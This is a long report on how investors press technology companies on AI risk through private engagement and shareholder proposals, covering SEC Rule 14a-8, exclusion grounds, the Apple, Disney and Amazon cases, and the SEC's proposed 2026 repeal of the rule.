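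Progress on the harder requests has been slow. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of companies with AI principles rose from 52 to 71 of the 200 the Alliance tracks, but the share of those principles that mention human rights fell from 60% to 53%. Progress on the easier request, publishing AI principles, may also be slowing. By 2026, 38% of major technology companies had published them, according to ESG Post's *World's most influential companies could unlock $1.3tn for net-zero transition, WBA finds*, compared with about 36% in 2024, if the two samples are comparable.

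Of the 76 companies that investors had approached by November 2025, 52 had replied and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Among the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively, giving investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. The other big US cloud companies sent a brief acknowledgement at most. Several of the largest hardware companies, a group that includes Apple and Nvidia, also did not engage, some of them after a productive first conversation in 2024.

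Many of the companies that were willing to talk, such as Nokia and Lenovo, do not build the leading models, which seriously limits this approach for anyone worried about the most advanced AI. Alibaba and Tencent, which do develop large models, were generally more responsive than the American platforms, so investors may have more access to some Chinese developers than to Google.

Some companies respond better to other kinds of pressure. Seventeen of the 76 companies dealt only with the investors, while 19 ignored the investors but answered the Alliance's researchers, who were going to publish a ranking whether or not the companies answered. The second group had about twice the average revenue of the first, mostly because it included a few very large companies. One possible explanation is that a very large company with secure control cares more about a public score than about a shareholder's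 private disapproval.

### What large funds say they expect

A big fund owns shares in thousands of companies and cannot write to them all, so it may publish what it expects of them instead. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund, published its views on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to be accountable for AI, companies to be open about how they use it and able to explain how it works, and managers to have a sound system for identifying and reducing its risks. Legal & General, a large British asset manager, asks companies to make a director or board committee accountable for AI, assess the safety of their products, including risks to human rights, and disclose how they govern the technology.

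These expectations are so general that most companies could claim to meet them. They matter more when a fund votes on them, and in 2024 both funds said they would support the unions' proposal on AI transparency at Apple. A proponent can also quote a fund's own policy when asking for its vote. For catastrophic risk, the most useful change would be for a large fund to name the tests it expects a developer to run before releasing an advanced model, because both funds' language on risk management is too general to commit a company to any particular test.

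### Withdrawing a proposal in return for a promise

An investor who files a shareholder proposal can offer to withdraw it in exchange for a commitment from the company. The company then avoids a public argument, a vote and perhaps a legal bill. The investor gets a commitment that even a majority vote could not guarantee, and avoids the risk of a very low vote, which can keep a proposal off the ballot for years. The two sides have to settle before the company prints its proxy statement, so the serious bargaining often happens in the few months after filing.

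Microsoft made a bargain of this kind in 2021. Shareholders had filed a proposal out of concern that government agencies were using Microsoft's technology to abuse people's rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. They withdrew it when the company agreed to commission an independent assessment of the human rights effects and publish the results. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag, whose report sets out its scope, method, detailed findings and recommendations. The World Benchmarking Alliance cites the report as good practice and says no other platform company has published detailed findings from such an assessment.

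Microsoft's promise to investigate and publish went well beyond a statement of principles, but it did not commit the company to stop any sales. The assessment covered US law enforcement agencies, so it could not have uncovered the Israeli military's surveillance data that later caused the company so much trouble. A proponent negotiating a similar deal on dangerous AI abilities would want the company to commit in advance to what it will do if the assessor finds a serious problem.

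Neither side has to announce a withdrawal, and a withdrawn proposal does not appear in the proxy statement, so the public record of these agreements is incomplete. Other shareholders have no say over the terms and lose the chance to vote on the proposal. If the company breaks the agreement, the proponent's usual remedy is to file again the following year. Repeal of Rule 14a-8 would weaken the threat of refiling, except at companies that choose to keep accepting proposals, as Microsoft has agreed to do.

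A company also gains less from this trade if it knows it will win the vote. Alphabet's founders hold enough votes to make defeat very unlikely, so its managers have little reason to offer concessions in exchange for a withdrawal. All ten shareholder proposals put to a vote at its 2026 meeting failed.

### What restrains the largest investors

Investors with enough votes to worry a board must be more careful about how they use them. Under US securities law, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report it. Investors who are not trying to influence control of the company can generally file a short form, Schedule 13G. The others must file Schedule 13D, normally within five business days, and explain where their money came from and what they plan to do. They then have two business days to report any material change. A manager of index funds may hold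 stakes of this size in hundreds or thousands of companies and trade their shares every day, so losing the right to file the short form would be a considerable burden.

In February 2025, SEC staff issued stricter guidance on which large shareholders may use Schedule 13G, the short form for disclosing their holdings. A large shareholder can still tell managers what it thinks and explain how its views may affect its votes. But it may lose the right to use the short form if it states or implies that it will vote against directors unless the company makes a specific change, including a change to a social or political policy. Earlier guidance was more permissive about engagement on such policies.

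Suppose a fund manager owns 6% of an AI company. It could tell the chair that boards ought to oversee tests for dangerous abilities, and that it considers such oversight when it votes. But it would risk its short-form status if it added that it would vote against the chair unless the board set up a committee by the spring. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. When BlackRock resumed its meetings, it began them by telling companies that it was not trying to control them.

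The practical effect is hard to measure. Managers can read a fund's published voting policy and work out what will happen if they ignore the fund. Still, a fund that has to avoid anything resembling an ultimatum will probably make vaguer requests, which a company can more easily dismiss.

At Alphabet, 5% of the Class A shares, the ordinary voting shares, would have been worth more than $100 billion in June 2026. Small investors such as Zevin and its allies held far less than that, even together, so the guidance left them free to threaten the directors, but they had very few votes to back up the threat.

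Working together can expose investors to lawsuits. In 2024 a group of Republican state attorneys general sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their holdings in coal companies to reduce coal output. The asset managers denied it, but such a lawsuit gives any large fund a reason to be cautious about joining competitors in asking AI companies to slow down. The World Benchmarking Alliance advises investors and civil society groups to pursue the same goals separately, because drawing investors into an advocacy campaign could backfire in the current regulatory climate.

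The law also generally bars a company from giving selected shareholders important information that it has withheld from the market, unless they agree to keep it confidential. If an executive told a fund manager that an unreleased model had failed a major safety test, the fund might have to stop trading the company's shares until the news became public, which is why many investors would rather not receive such information.

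### Whether private talks achieve more than votes

Because these conversations are confidential, outsiders can rarely tell how hard an investor pushed or what the company gave up. The software company SAP, for example, has reviewed about 1,500 uses of AI under its ethics process and says it declines those that fall short. The Alliance presents this as good practice but does not report how many SAP has declined, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is. Fund managers advertise their engagement to clients, which gives them a motive to count a pleasant meeting as a success. A company can also keep an investor talking until the deadline for filing a proposal has passed.

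Defenders of private talks reply that executives speak more frankly and concede more easily in private. They have some good evidence. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998) studied the letters that TIAA-CREF, a large American pension manager, exchanged with 45 companies between 1992 and 1996. TIAA-CREF reached agreements with more than 95% of them, usually without a vote, and the researchers independently confirmed that at least 87% of the companies acted on the agreement.

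TIAA-CREF was among the largest shareholders in the country, and its talks with companies were about corporate governance, such as the make-up of boards. A company could agree to its requests without changing a product. The evidence on AI is more limited, but it also suggests that private talks achieve more than shareholder proposals. Nineteen companies published principles after investors approached them, while none of the AI proposals voted on by June 2026 passed. This comparison overstates the advantage of private talks, because publishing principles takes little effort and a proposal can influence a company without passing.

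Investors can make their talks with companies easier to check without revealing what anyone said in confidence. They can publish what they asked for, when they asked and whether the company replied, and set a date after which they will file a shareholder proposal. The Alliance began doing some of this in 2025 by naming the companies that had not responded. It now recommends shareholder proposals when a very influential company discloses little and there is clear evidence of risk or harm.

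## Filing a proposal and keeping it on the ballot

An investor whose letters and meetings have not persuaded a company can put the request to other shareholders under Rule 14a-8. The SEC proposed repealing the rule in September 2026, but the repeal has not taken effect, so companies must still follow it. The investor has to meet the filing requirements, and the company may then try to leave the proposal off the ballot. SEC staff no longer give their view when the two sides disagree, so the company decides unless the investor sues.

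### Who can file, and by when

The text of the rule, the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, gives investors a choice between holding a small amount for a long time and a larger amount for a shorter time. They must have held, without a break, at least one of these amounts of the company's voting shares:

- $2,000 for three years
- $15,000 for two years
- $25,000 for one year

Until the SEC changed the rule in 2020, shareholders could file a proposal after holding $2,000 of stock for one year, according to the SEC's guide to the changes. Investors cannot combine their holdings to reach the required amount. The waiting period matters most at newly listed companies. Someone who bought Anthropic shares when the company went public in November 2026 cannot file until November 2027, however many they bought.

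The investor must send the company proof of ownership, usually a letter from a broker or bank, and promise to keep the shares until the meeting. The proposal and the argument for it can total at most 500 words. Each person may file only one proposal per meeting, whether directly or through someone else, so investors with several concerns about a company often divide them among themselves. The investor or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither attends and there is no good reason for the absence, the company can leave out that investor's proposals for the next two calendar years.

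The company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. Alphabet released its 2026 statement on 24 April, so proposals for its 2027 meeting are due by about 25 December 2026. If the paperwork has a correctable fault, the company has 14 days to point it out, and the investor then has 14 days to fix it. A company that intends to leave a proposal out must notify the SEC and the investor at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement. If Alphabet files on the same date in 2027, that notice is due in early February.

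### Filing again after a defeat

A defeated proposal can return if enough shareholders supported it. It needs 5% support if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice and 25% if they have voted three or more times. If the latest vote fell short and took place within the past three calendar years, the company can leave out any proposal on "substantially the same subject matter". The thresholds used to be 3%, 6% and 10%, according to *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026).

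These levels already affect several AI campaigns. The table uses voting figures from Glass Lewis and, for Amazon's 2024 vote, from Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026).

| Proposal | Latest support | Support needed | Can the company leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight by the audit committee, Alphabet | 3.7% in 2026 | At least 5% | Yes |
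| Data used to build AI, Alphabet | 12.3% in 2026, after 12.4% in 2025 | At least 15% | Yes |
| Data used to build AI, Meta | 10.2% in 2026, after 9.9% in 2025 | At least 15% | Yes |
| Data centres and climate targets, Amazon | 18.4% in 2026, after 20.1% in 2025 | 15%, if these were the only votes | No |
| Human rights and technology contracts, Amazon | 16.8% in 2024 | 25% | Yes, and in 2026 Amazon did |

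Even the fairly popular climate proposal at Amazon may not stay on the ballot. After a third vote in 2027, it would need 25% support to return the following year, and its support has been falling. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes count towards the total, which makes every threshold harder to reach.

A proponent concerned about catastrophic risk therefore has a reason not to file too early. If a first proposal went to a vote in 2027 and got 4%, the company could keep the subject off its ballot until 2031, which is a long time given how quickly AI is developing. It would be safer to find out before filing whether a few large shareholders are willing to support the proposal.

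### How wording can get a proposal excluded

The rule gives companies thirteen grounds for leaving out a proposal, and the company has to show that at least one applies. AI proposals most often run into the ordinary business exclusion, which covers day-to-day management. The SEC explained in 1998 that it is impractical for shareholders to decide matters such as hiring, production quality or the choice of suppliers at an annual meeting. It made an exception for proposals that focus on a social issue significant enough to go beyond daily business.

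Asking for a report doesn't help keep a proposal on the ballot if the report's subject is ordinary business. A request for a report on how a company decides which AI models to release sounds like a question about product launches. A request about how the board oversees the risk that a model could help someone cause mass casualties has a much better chance, because the social issue is the subject of the request and not just a reason for making it.

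A company can still exclude a proposal on a significant issue from the ballot for micromanagement, which means asking shareholders to settle complex matters in too much detail. If an investor asked a company to hold back any model that scores above 20% on a named biology test until three named laboratories approve it, the company would have a good case for excluding the proposal. The company would find it harder to exclude a request for a report on when it would delay a model. This helps explain why so many AI proposals ask for reports.

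Proponents cannot reliably avoid the problem by moving the details from the request to the supporting argument, because SEC staff traditionally read the two together. Instead, they often leave the details to the board. For example, the proposal that Amazon left off its ballot in 2026 asked for a list of conflicts between the company's AI policy and its sales, but only "at the Board's discretion".

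A company can also leave a proposal off the ballot if it has already substantially implemented the request. Alphabet could exclude a request to publish AI principles, for example, because it already publishes them. It could not use this ground to exclude a request to disclose how often its safety tests have delayed a release, unless it has disclosed that too. More detail makes a proposal harder to exclude on this ground but easier to exclude as micromanagement, so a proponent has to ask for something the company has not yet disclosed without telling managers how to do their jobs.

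Economic relevance is a less common ground for exclusion. It applies to operations that account for less than 5% of a company's assets, of its net earnings and of its sales, unless they are otherwise significant to the business. AI is too important to Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft for them to exclude a general AI proposal on this ground, but a proposal about a single contract is easier to exclude. Project Nimbus, at $1.2 billion, is far below 5% of annual sales at either Google or Amazon, so a proponent would do better to ask about all government customers and cite the contract as an example.

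If two investors file nearly the same request, the company can also leave out the one that arrived later. This could easily happen with AI, since groups with opposing politics have filed proposals that match almost clause for clause. A company can also leave out a proposal that questions a director's competence, judgment or character. Many chief executives are directors, so an investor who uses the supporting argument to call the chief executive reckless about safety may lose the whole proposal.

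### The Apple and Disney decisions

For decades, a company that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot sent SEC staff a no-action request, asking them to agree not to recommend enforcement if it did so. The proponent could reply, and staff then gave their view. That view was not legally binding, but companies and investors generally accepted it.

The best-known AI decisions concern the AFL-CIO's requests for reports on how Apple and Disney use AI. Apple's lawyer, Ronald Mueller of Gibson Dunn, argued that AI was part of "virtually every one of its products", from Siri to the Apple Watch's fall detection, so a report could cover everything from product research to employee benefits. In the correspondence, which the SEC (2024) published in full, he compared the request to earlier proposals about the choice of technology. SEC staff had let the utility PG&E leave out a proposal on "smart"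 electricity meters, and the railway CSX leave out one on converting its fleet to fuel cells. He also argued that ethical guidelines and the automation of jobs were ordinary matters for management, and that asking about every use of AI was micromanagement.

The union's funds replied that AI had become a significant social issue. They pointed to hearings in Congress, nearly 1,200 recorded AI incidents and controversies since 2009, and the choice of "AI" as Collins Dictionary's word of the year. They also cited decisions in which staff had refused to let Amazon omit proposals on facial recognition in 2019 or to let Alphabet omit proposals on discriminatory algorithms and military uses of AI in 2022. They used Apple's own description of its products as evidence that the company depended heavily on AI, and noted that it had said nothing about the ethics of using it. On micromanagement, they said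 they had deliberately left AI undefined so that the board could decide what to disclose.

Disney's lawyer made most of the same arguments and added one about copyright. Disney said the proposal would involve shareholders in complex legal judgments that the company's lawyers already made, because it raised the use of AI to create artistic works. The proponents, who included New York City pension funds, called the argument about technology choice a "red herring", since they had not asked Disney to use or avoid any technology. They also argued that Disney's existing conduct rules applied to people, not AI systems, according to the letters published by the SEC (2024).

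On 3 January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney skip shareholder votes on AI proposals (Reuters, *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI*, 2024). They told both companies that the proposals went beyond ordinary business and did not seek to micromanage. Apple's shareholders later rejected the proposal they voted on. In April, the SEC (2024) refused a similar request from the entertainment company Paramount for the same reasons.

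Staff did not explain which of the union's arguments had persuaded them, so the decisions are a limited guide to other proposals.

Both companies objected that these proposals covered AI in general, but accepted that particular uses of AI could raise significant social issues. That concession may be more useful to safety campaigners, because a proposal about AI-assisted biological weapons would be much less open to the companies' objection.

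### What changed in February 2025

Staff decided the Apple and Disney cases under guidance from 2021, under which they considered whether an issue had a broad impact on society. On 12 February 2025 they replaced it with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M (SLB 14M), under which the issue also had to be significant to the particular company. The bulletin restored stricter guidance on micromanagement, which could apply to a proposal that requested a very detailed report or a specific method or timetable. Companies could also argue more easily that a proposal lacked economic relevance, because a proponent who raised a social or ethical concern about a small part of the business now had to connect it to a significant effect on the company.

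The following month, staff allowed five companies to leave out proposals on lobbying, according to Grogan-Fenn. Proposals on that subject at Amazon had received at least 23.5% support every year from 2020 to 2024, so even a request with substantial support could be kept off the ballot.

The bulletin probably hurt proposals less at companies that build advanced AI than at others. These companies can hardly argue that AI is insignificant to their business, and Apple's claim about its products would have helped the union under the new test. A proponent at a bank or supermarket would have more trouble meeting that test. But proposals at every company became more likely to be excluded for micromanagement. Apple's complaint about having to report on every use of AI would have had a better chance in 2025 than in 2024.

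One AI proposal that stayed on the ballot asked Amazon to explain how it would meet its climate commitments as AI raised its demand for energy. Amazon told the SEC on 20 January 2025 that it wanted to omit the proposal, but it still appeared in the proxy statement (Rinkerman, 2025, *AI Proxy Wars*). It may have helped that the proposal asked about commitments Amazon had already made and did not tell the company how to meet them.

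### The SEC staff stop giving their view

On 17 November 2025 the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which handled these disputes, announced that it would stop responding to nearly all no-action requests for the season running to September 2026. It blamed a long government shutdown and a backlog of other filings. It would still respond to companies that argued a proposal was improper under state law, but none did.

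Companies could still get a letter that season saying that staff did not object to an exclusion. The company had to state, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, and staff relied solely on that statement.

On 14 August 2026 the division ended this arrangement too. It will no longer respond to no-action requests on any ground or send letters saying it does not object. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) says that the division wants to concentrate on reviewing other filings and that companies and investors already have plenty of guidance.

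A company that leaves out a proposal must still submit a notice through the SEC's online form at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement, and send the proponent a copy. The notice must include the proposal, the company's reasons for leaving it out, and a lawyer's opinion if those reasons depend on state or foreign law. The proponent can still send the SEC a reply, but staff won't rule on it.

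The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended the change in July 2026, before the division took the last step. He said "the world did not end" when staff stopped responding, as quoted in *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026). According to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026), he also said that companies had left out proposals at about the same rate as the year before, and that several investor groups had reported more engagement with companies. As You Sow, a non-profit that files many proposals, objected in *SEC Decision to Permanently Abandon No-Action Process* (2026) that both sides had lost a "neutral referee".

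The August announcement changed less than the one in November. Keel, May and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that companies lost only a letter that had never assessed their reasons. Companies had already been making their own legal judgments for a season. Atkins's figure for the whole market is somewhat reassuring, but an overall rate can stay the same while results at a particular company change considerably.

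### Amazon before and after

Amazon tries to exclude more proposals than Alphabet or Meta. In 2025 it made twelve requests to do so. SEC staff agreed with five, proponents withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

At least one of the twelve proposals in 2025, the request about data centres and climate commitments, concerned AI. It was one of the four that went to a vote, and it received 20.1% of the vote. Shareholders voted on two other AI proposals that year, one on board oversight of AI and human rights and one on the use of data, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2025 summary*.

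One of the seven proposals in 2026 was explicitly about responsible AI. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked Amazon to report on whether its sales of AI and cloud services were consistent with its "Responsible AI Approach". That policy covers safety, which Amazon defines as preventing harmful output and misuse. The full text, in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, cites Project Nimbus and Amazon's work for the US Department of Homeland Security. In the proposal, "misalignment" means a mismatch between Amazon's policy and its sales, not AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

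Amazon relied on the refiling levels. Its lawyer, Ronald Mueller, had lost the argument over Apple's proposal two years earlier. In a letter dated 19 January 2026, he said that the request raised "the same substantive concerns" as the group's earlier proposals. The group's 2024 proposal, which asked whether Amazon's technology contracts contributed to human rights violations, had received 16.8% of the vote. That was enough to allow refiling after two votes but not after three. On 30 January staff replied that they would not object to Amazon leaving the request off the ballot, Bloomberg Government reported.

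Amazon had a fairly strong case for excluding the proposal as a repeat. The new proposal measured Amazon's conduct against an AI policy, which the proponents could have presented as a new subject, but most of the argument was still about government customers and human rights. Grogan-Fenn thinks staff might well have accepted this exclusion if they had still been deciding. The loss of this vote is therefore weak evidence of how the staff's withdrawal affected AI proposals. A request about how Amazon tests its own models would have been much harder to treat as a repeat.

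Other exclusions were more debatable. Amazon cited micromanagement to exclude shareholder James McRitchie's proposal on lobbying and an Oklahoma endowment's proposal on gaps in pay and benefits. Grogan-Fenn calls the use of that ground highly contested, although SEC staff might have sided with Amazon on lobbying, given their decisions in March 2025.

The comparison between the two years is suggestive but involves few cases. In 2025, Amazon failed on four of the nine requests that proponents did not settle by withdrawing their proposals, and in 2026 it failed on none. Some of that difference may be because Amazon chose its cases more carefully, since it challenged fewer proposals, or because SLB 14M applied for the whole of the 2026 season. But Amazon also knew that staff would not overrule it, which is probably the main reason every exclusion held.

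A different AI proposal at Amazon's 2026 meeting shows how much a place on the ballot matters. The proposal, for an advisory council on AI that would include workers, received 0.001% of the vote. A result that low probably means the proposal was not on the proxy card, so almost nobody who voted in advance could support it.

Alphabet and Meta used exclusions much less. Alphabet gave one notice in each of the two years. Meta gave two in 2025 and none in 2026, even though excluding proposals had become easier. Their founders control enough votes to defeat any proposal, so the companies gain little by keeping one off the ballot and may annoy other investors. A vote is riskier for Amazon, because its founder, Jeff Bezos, holds only about 9% of its shares, and a lobbying proposal there received 47% support in 2022.

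### Taking an exclusion to court

An investor who thinks a company has broken the rule can ask a court to order it to print the proposal. Fenwick's *SEC to Discontinue Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026) says litigation is the only way left to resolve these disputes. Six proponents sued during the 2026 season. In one case, Debevoise reports, a federal court in Massachusetts ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal in its proxy materials. The court issued a preliminary injunction, an order made before a full trial, so a proponent can win in time for the meeting.

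A proponent who wants to sue has little time, though. Amazon sent its notice about the AI proposal 80 days before it filed its proxy statement on 9 April, the shortest notice the rule allows. The proponent would have had to find a lawyer, sue and obtain an order in that time. That is realistic for a large pension fund, but much less so for a small investor who qualified with $2,000 of shares.

Investors can also embarrass a company for excluding a proposal. In April 2026 SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged Amazon's shareholders to vote against four directors they held responsible for keeping proposals off the ballot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that all eleven of the company's nominees won election the following month. Keel and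 colleagues at the law firm Jones Day still advise companies to consider how investors and proxy advisers will react before leaving a proposal out.

A proponent should choose an AI test case carefully, because a ruling that AI safety is ordinary business could harm other campaigns. Any AI company could cite it in its next notice. The Apple and Disney decisions would help in court, since they show that staff once thought AI important enough for a shareholder vote, but they don't bind a judge, and staff have since withdrawn the guidance behind them. The best proposal to defend would be a short request for a report on a severe and widely recognised danger, at a company that has publicly acknowledged the danger but disclosed little about how it manages it.

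## Reaching a vote if the SEC repeals its shareholder proposal rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents, mainly their charters and bylaws. An investor with $2,000 of Alphabet shares could still write to the board, but would probably have no cheap way to ask the other shareholders what they thought.

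Investors had some warning in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the SEC to "consider revising or rescinding" its rules on shareholder proposals. Two months later, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Advocates Are Fighting the Wrong Battle on Rule 14a-8* (2026) criticised large investors for treating the SEC staff's withdrawal from disputes as temporary.

### How management could vote other people's shares

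The SEC also wants to change Rule 14a-4(c), which would make it harder to win votes without Rule 14a-8. A shareholder who returns a company's proxy card usually lets management decide how to vote on matters the card does not list. At present, a proponent can block that power by notifying the company in time and sending its own proxy materials to the holders of enough shares to carry the proposal. Under the amendment, neither step would stop management, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The company would have to:

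- describe the proposal briefly in its proxy statement and disclose how it intends to vote
- refer to that description on the proxy card
- include a box on the card that shareholders can tick to stop management from using their votes

The company could treat an unticked box on its proxy card as permission to vote the shares as management chooses. Suppose shareholders return cards for 100 million shares, and an investor raises a proposal at the meeting asking for outside safety tests. Holders of 20 million of those shares support it. If none of them notices the box, management can vote all 100 million shares against the proposal. If all of them tick it, management can vote only the remaining 80 million against, but the proposal still gets no votes from the supporters' 20 million, because ticking the box only withholds their shares. To vote in favour, those shareholders would have to attend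 the meeting or return a card from the proponent.

A company would need to provide only one box for all the proposals it left off its card. Unless the company chose to provide more, a shareholder who used the box to withhold votes on an AI safety request would also withhold them on unrelated requests, such as one about diversity programmes.

The SEC argues that the change would give each shareholder more control. This is partly right, because a proponent's mailing can currently stop management from voting the shares of people who would have been happy to let it. But shareholders would have just as much control if management could vote their shares only when they ticked a box to allow it. The SEC considered reversing the default in this way, and also requiring a separate box for each proposal, but proposed neither.

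### Notices of exempt solicitation

A second SEC proposal, published the same day, would end the notices investors file for exempt solicitations, such as Zevin's appeal to Alphabet's shareholders. Investors who own more than $5 million of the relevant shares must file these notices on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Investor Advocates for Social Justice filed one in October for the human rights proposal at Microsoft because the proponents' holdings exceeded that amount.

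Smaller investors have already lost this option. The law firm Pomerantz (2026) explains that for nearly a decade they could file notices voluntarily, which spared them the cost of distributing an appeal themselves. In January 2026 SEC staff began objecting to voluntary notices, saying the requirement was meant to inform the public about appeals by large shareholders, according to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation* (2026). WilmerHale adds that staff were also responding to abuses.

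Under the new proposal, nobody could file one. Investors could still publish an appeal on their own websites or email it to fund managers. A well-connected pension fund would therefore lose little, but a small religious order would find it harder to reach investors who did not already know about its campaign.

### The SEC's case for repeal

The SEC mainly argues that it never had the power to make the rule. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how people solicit proxies. The SEC now says Rule 14a-8 goes further and intrudes on corporate law, which is left to the states unless Congress expressly says otherwise. WilmerHale notes that many observers see the rule as a kind of federal common law governing what shareholders may vote on.

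The history of AI proposals lends that criticism some support, since SEC staff changed their test a year after the Apple decision and Congress had not told them which test to use. But the SEC has had the rule since 1942 and has repeatedly affirmed its authority, including in 2022. The traditional defence of the rule is that most shareholders vote before the meeting, so they need to know what other owners plan to raise there. On that view, printing proposals is part of running a fair proxy vote.

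The SEC (2026) also gives policy reasons that do not depend on the legal argument. It says many of the rule's original justifications have not held up or matter less today, and that the rule may have discouraged states from writing their own laws. SEC chairman Paul Atkins presents repeal as a chance for states to compete to attract companies.

Competition between states could produce useful experiments, but it could also favour managers, since the board usually initiates a company's move to another state. Critics quoted in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) warn of a "race to bottom". A state that made shareholder proposals easy to file might attract very few companies, even if pension funds praised it.

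According to McRitchie, who files proposals himself and opposes repeal, the SEC estimates that repeal would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot cost about $490,000, a trivial amount for a company that size. The cost would matter more to a small company that received several proposals.

### What investors say in reply

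McRitchie's main complaint about these figures is that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He cites studies linking some successful governance proposals to higher share prices. Those studies have little bearing on AI safety, and nobody has a reliable way to put a dollar value on a warning about a disaster that may never happen. Still, any rule looks wasteful if its costs have a dollar figure and its benefits do not. The objection applies only to the SEC's policy reasons, because the rule's benefits don't affect whether the SEC has the authority for it.

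The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), whose members include large pension funds, says investors often vote against proposals but still want to hear what other owners think. CII's *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8* calls the proposal process a "pressure-release valve" that is cheaper and less disruptive than a lawsuit or a fight over board seats. This argument applies especially to index funds, which cannot simply sell their shares.

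Josh Zinner, who heads the religious investors' coalition ICCR, called the repeal "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders", as quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. More than a dozen state treasurers also objected, and Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, asked the SEC to withdraw the plan. Opposition also comes from the conservative National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), which has been asking companies to keep accepting proposals whatever the SEC does.

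Before the SEC published its plan, Sanford Lewis of the Shareholder Rights Group, Zinner and others petitioned the agency to try milder changes first. One was to keep the rule and leave disputes to the courts. Another was for staff to record most decisions in a simple chart, as they did from 2019 to 2022, and write full letters only for important questions. Lewis also warned in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that repeal would lead to more votes against directors and more lawsuits.

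The petition treats the 2026 season as a preview of what companies do when SEC staff don't review their decisions to exclude proposals. It says that proposals on newer subjects such as AI suffered because staff had issued no guidance on them, and that some companies excluded proposals from small investors who seemed unlikely to sue. These are the proponents' own conclusions, and the petition cautions against using one unusual season as a forecast. The proponents expect companies to exclude more proposals once they are confident that the change is permanent. But some companies might exclude fewer, to avoid annoying the large funds that vote on their directors.

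### Where the repeal stands

Comments closed on 20 November. By 1 December the SEC had not held its final vote, which McRitchie thinks could come before the main 2027 voting season. Investors who want a vote at Alphabet's next meeting should still file by its December deadline.

Shareholders who submit a proposal can't be sure that the rule will still protect it by the time of the meeting. Federal agencies normally allow at least 30 days before a new rule takes effect, but may act faster when they are lifting a restriction. If the SEC voted in January, a company might argue that it no longer had to print a proposal it had received in December. McRitchie wants Congress to press for a transition in which the current rule covers every proposal already submitted.

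Opponents also want hearings before the SEC's final vote. Congress could overturn a repeal, but only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and President Trump asked the SEC to consider repeal. A federal law on shareholder proposals would face the same obstacle, although McRitchie reports that some supporters of repeal favour one.

A lawsuit looks more promising. Experts told Webb and Gambetta that one could pause the repeal. In 2011, business groups persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down a different SEC rule on shareholder voting because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects. Opponents of the repeal could cite that ruling and make the same complaint about the missing value of benefits.

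Anyone suing to overturn the repeal would probably have to defeat both the SEC's legal argument that it lacks authority for the rule and its policy reasons for repeal. A court might well reject the legal argument, because judges no longer defer to an agency's view of its own powers after a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. The repeal could still survive on the policy reasons, which is presumably why the SEC described them as independent. If the court instead agreed that the SEC lacked authority, a later SEC could not restore the rule without a new law from Congress.

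### The routes that would remain

Without Rule 14a-8, a proponent would have these options:

| Route | Likely cost to the proponent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A right under state law | Low once a law exists, but lobbying for one could be expensive | No state now requires companies to publish proposals |
| A bylaw or agreement guaranteeing access | Mostly drafting and legal advice, if filed before repeal | Needs the board's consent or a majority of votes |
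| The proponent's own proxy materials | Possibly more than $1 million at a large company | Shareholders must choose to use a second card |
| A proposal from the floor | Legal advice and attendance | Management can vote nearly all the proxies against it |

### What state law offers

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its relations with shareholders, wherever its headquarters are. A California law on shareholder proposals could cover Apple, which is incorporated there, but probably not Alphabet, which is based there but incorporated in Delaware. The Pulitzer Center reports that no US state requires a board to publish shareholder proposals.

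Delaware law lets shareholders raise proper business at an annual meeting, but it is unclear whether that includes advisory proposals, which the board may ignore. Some lawyers argue that shareholders have no right to make them. SEC Chairman Atkins has expressed support for this ground for exclusion, which companies have rarely used, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process for 2026 Proxy Season* (2025). If Delaware's courts agreed, Alphabet or Amazon could refuse to put an advisory proposal about AI safety to a vote. Proponents might then have to propose binding bylaws, which shareholders clearly can vote on, within limits the state's courts have set.

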